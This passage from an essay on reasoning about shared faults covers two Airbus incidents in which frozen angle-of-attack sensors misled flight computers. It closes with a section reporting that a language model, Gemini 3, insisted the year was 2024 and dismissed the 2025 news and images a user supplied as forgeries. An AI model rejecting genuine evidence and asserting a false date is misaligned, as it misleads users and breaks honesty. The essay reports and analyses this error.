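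One check had already exposed the fault. In steady flight the wings' lift balances the aircraft's weight, and the lift depends on the angle of attack and the speed, so a computer can work out the weight from those two. Another computer calculates the weight by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The two results disagreed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it. This comparison could detect the fault even when two sensors agreed, because ice in a vane doesn't affect the record of fuel.

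The computers' reliance on the two sensors had a reasonable basis, since such sensors usually work and these two agreed, but it was mistaken because the rinsing had caused faults in both. The crew's reliance on the protection is harder to defend, because they were testing whether it worked while depending on it to keep them safe. The manufacturer's manual for such flights requires crews to allow for the system failing, decide beforehand how to stop the test, and fly at a much greater height. The crew had no training for such flights and had improvised the test.

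Stronger laws of nature would have made no difference. Water froze in the sensors as it always does at low temperatures, and the wings lost lift as the laws of aerodynamics imply. But the particular assumption that nothing had got into these two sensors was false.

### The sensor the computer rejected

A very similar fault caused the opposite error six years later. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, when its first sensor froze at 4.2 degrees and its second at 4.6, according to the German investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015). Aircraft can safely fly at a larger angle when slow than when fast, so the computers lowered their limit as the aircraft gained speed. When the limit reached 4.2 degrees, the calculated angle was 0.3 degrees above it.

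The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, although its real angle of attack was safe. The captain stopped the descent by pulling his control stick fully back. He then had to hold it more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level.

As long as the first two sensors' data units are available, the computers use only those two to calculate the angle, so they were already ignoring the third sensor, which was working. About a minute after the descent began, they also rejected the third sensor's data unit because its value was too far from the others.

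The rejection rule compares each sensor with the average of all three. If the third sensor had read 1.5 degrees, the average would have been about 3.4. The frozen sensors would have been 0.8 and 1.2 degrees away from it, and the accurate one 1.9 degrees away. Two sensors with the same fault pull the average towards themselves and make the accurate one look like the outlier.

The rule is less reasonable the more often sensors share faults. Suppose any one sensor freezes on one flight in 100,000. If the sensors fail independently, a disagreement between one sensor and two matching ones is at least 100,000 times more likely to come from a fault in the one than from faults in both of the others. But if a common cause freezes that particular pair at similar angles once in three million flights, the odds drop to about 30 to 1. The rule would still be right about 97 per cent of the time, but a matching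 pair would not be conclusive.

By 2014 there was evidence that shared faults happened. One case was the crash off Perpignan. Another, described in a directive from the European regulator, EASA (2012), was an Airbus A330 whose sensors all became blocked during a climb, so no working sensor was left to give a different reading. The regulator suspected that a plate fitted to the sensors had contributed. The original designers had been justified in trusting a matching pair on the evidence they had, but by 2014 that trust was less justified.

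The technicians on the ground had more information than the computers' rule used. An automatic message had given them the values from all three sensors. The aircraft's fault display listed the third sensor, and the technicians first suggested checking the values and, if necessary, switching off that sensor's data unit. The crew tried this and nothing changed. Sixteen minutes later, the technicians wrote that, judging by the values, the first two sensors might be frozen. Nearly an hour after the descent, the crew switched off the second sensor's unit, which disabled the protection. The aircraft then flew normally and landed safely.

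A controller could have suspected the frozen sensors from their own records. Turbulence and small changes of speed keep a working vane moving. If a working sensor repeated its previous value half the time, sixty repeats in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁸. According to BFU, several operators had searched their flight data for sensors that stayed constant when they shouldn't have. So a single stream of data can sometimes reveal a fault, if the fault produces a pattern that almost never occurs when the sensor is working.

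The manufacturer later examined the sensors and found no damage or contamination that explained the blockage. Crews were told to switch off two of the three data units if the fault recurred, and a further directive, EASA's *Navigation* (2015), dealt with replacing the sensors. Both measures relied on what had happened on a few flights, and neither required anyone to know whether the laws behind them were necessary.

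### A language model that rejected the date

People use a language model for months or years after the date its training text ends. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described trying Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. The model's training text ran only to 2024, and it kept answering that the year was 2024. When he gave it news articles, pictures and search results from 2025, it replied that they were fakes and listed supposed signs that the pictures were artificial. Karpathy then realised that he hadn't switched on the model's web search, and once he did, it accepted the date.

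In the greenhouse analogy, the model treated a change in the air as a fault in the probe. Its suspicion had some basis, because people do try to mislead language models, and a forged article can contain the same words as a real one. If forgery and a new year both predict exactly the same articles, which explanation is more likely depends on how probable each was beforehand.

But the model went wrong here, because the public record up to 2024 contains plenty of information about how developers build language models and how long people use them. On that evidence, a conversation is much more likely to happen after the training text ends than before. Suppose a model comes out six months after its last text and people use it for two years. Every conversation then happens after the text ends, so the hypothesis that no time has passed deserves almost no weight. A 2025 article could still be forged,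 but the year would probably be later than 2024 anyway.

The chicken had no record of earlier flocks, so its confidence was reasonable on its evidence. Gemini's evidence included many earlier models that people had used after their training ended, which made its confidence in the date unreasonable. The web search helped because it supplied articles that Karpathy had not selected. No law of nature fixes the year in which someone will use a language model, but Gemini only needed to apply to itself an ordinary regularity about how people use such systems.
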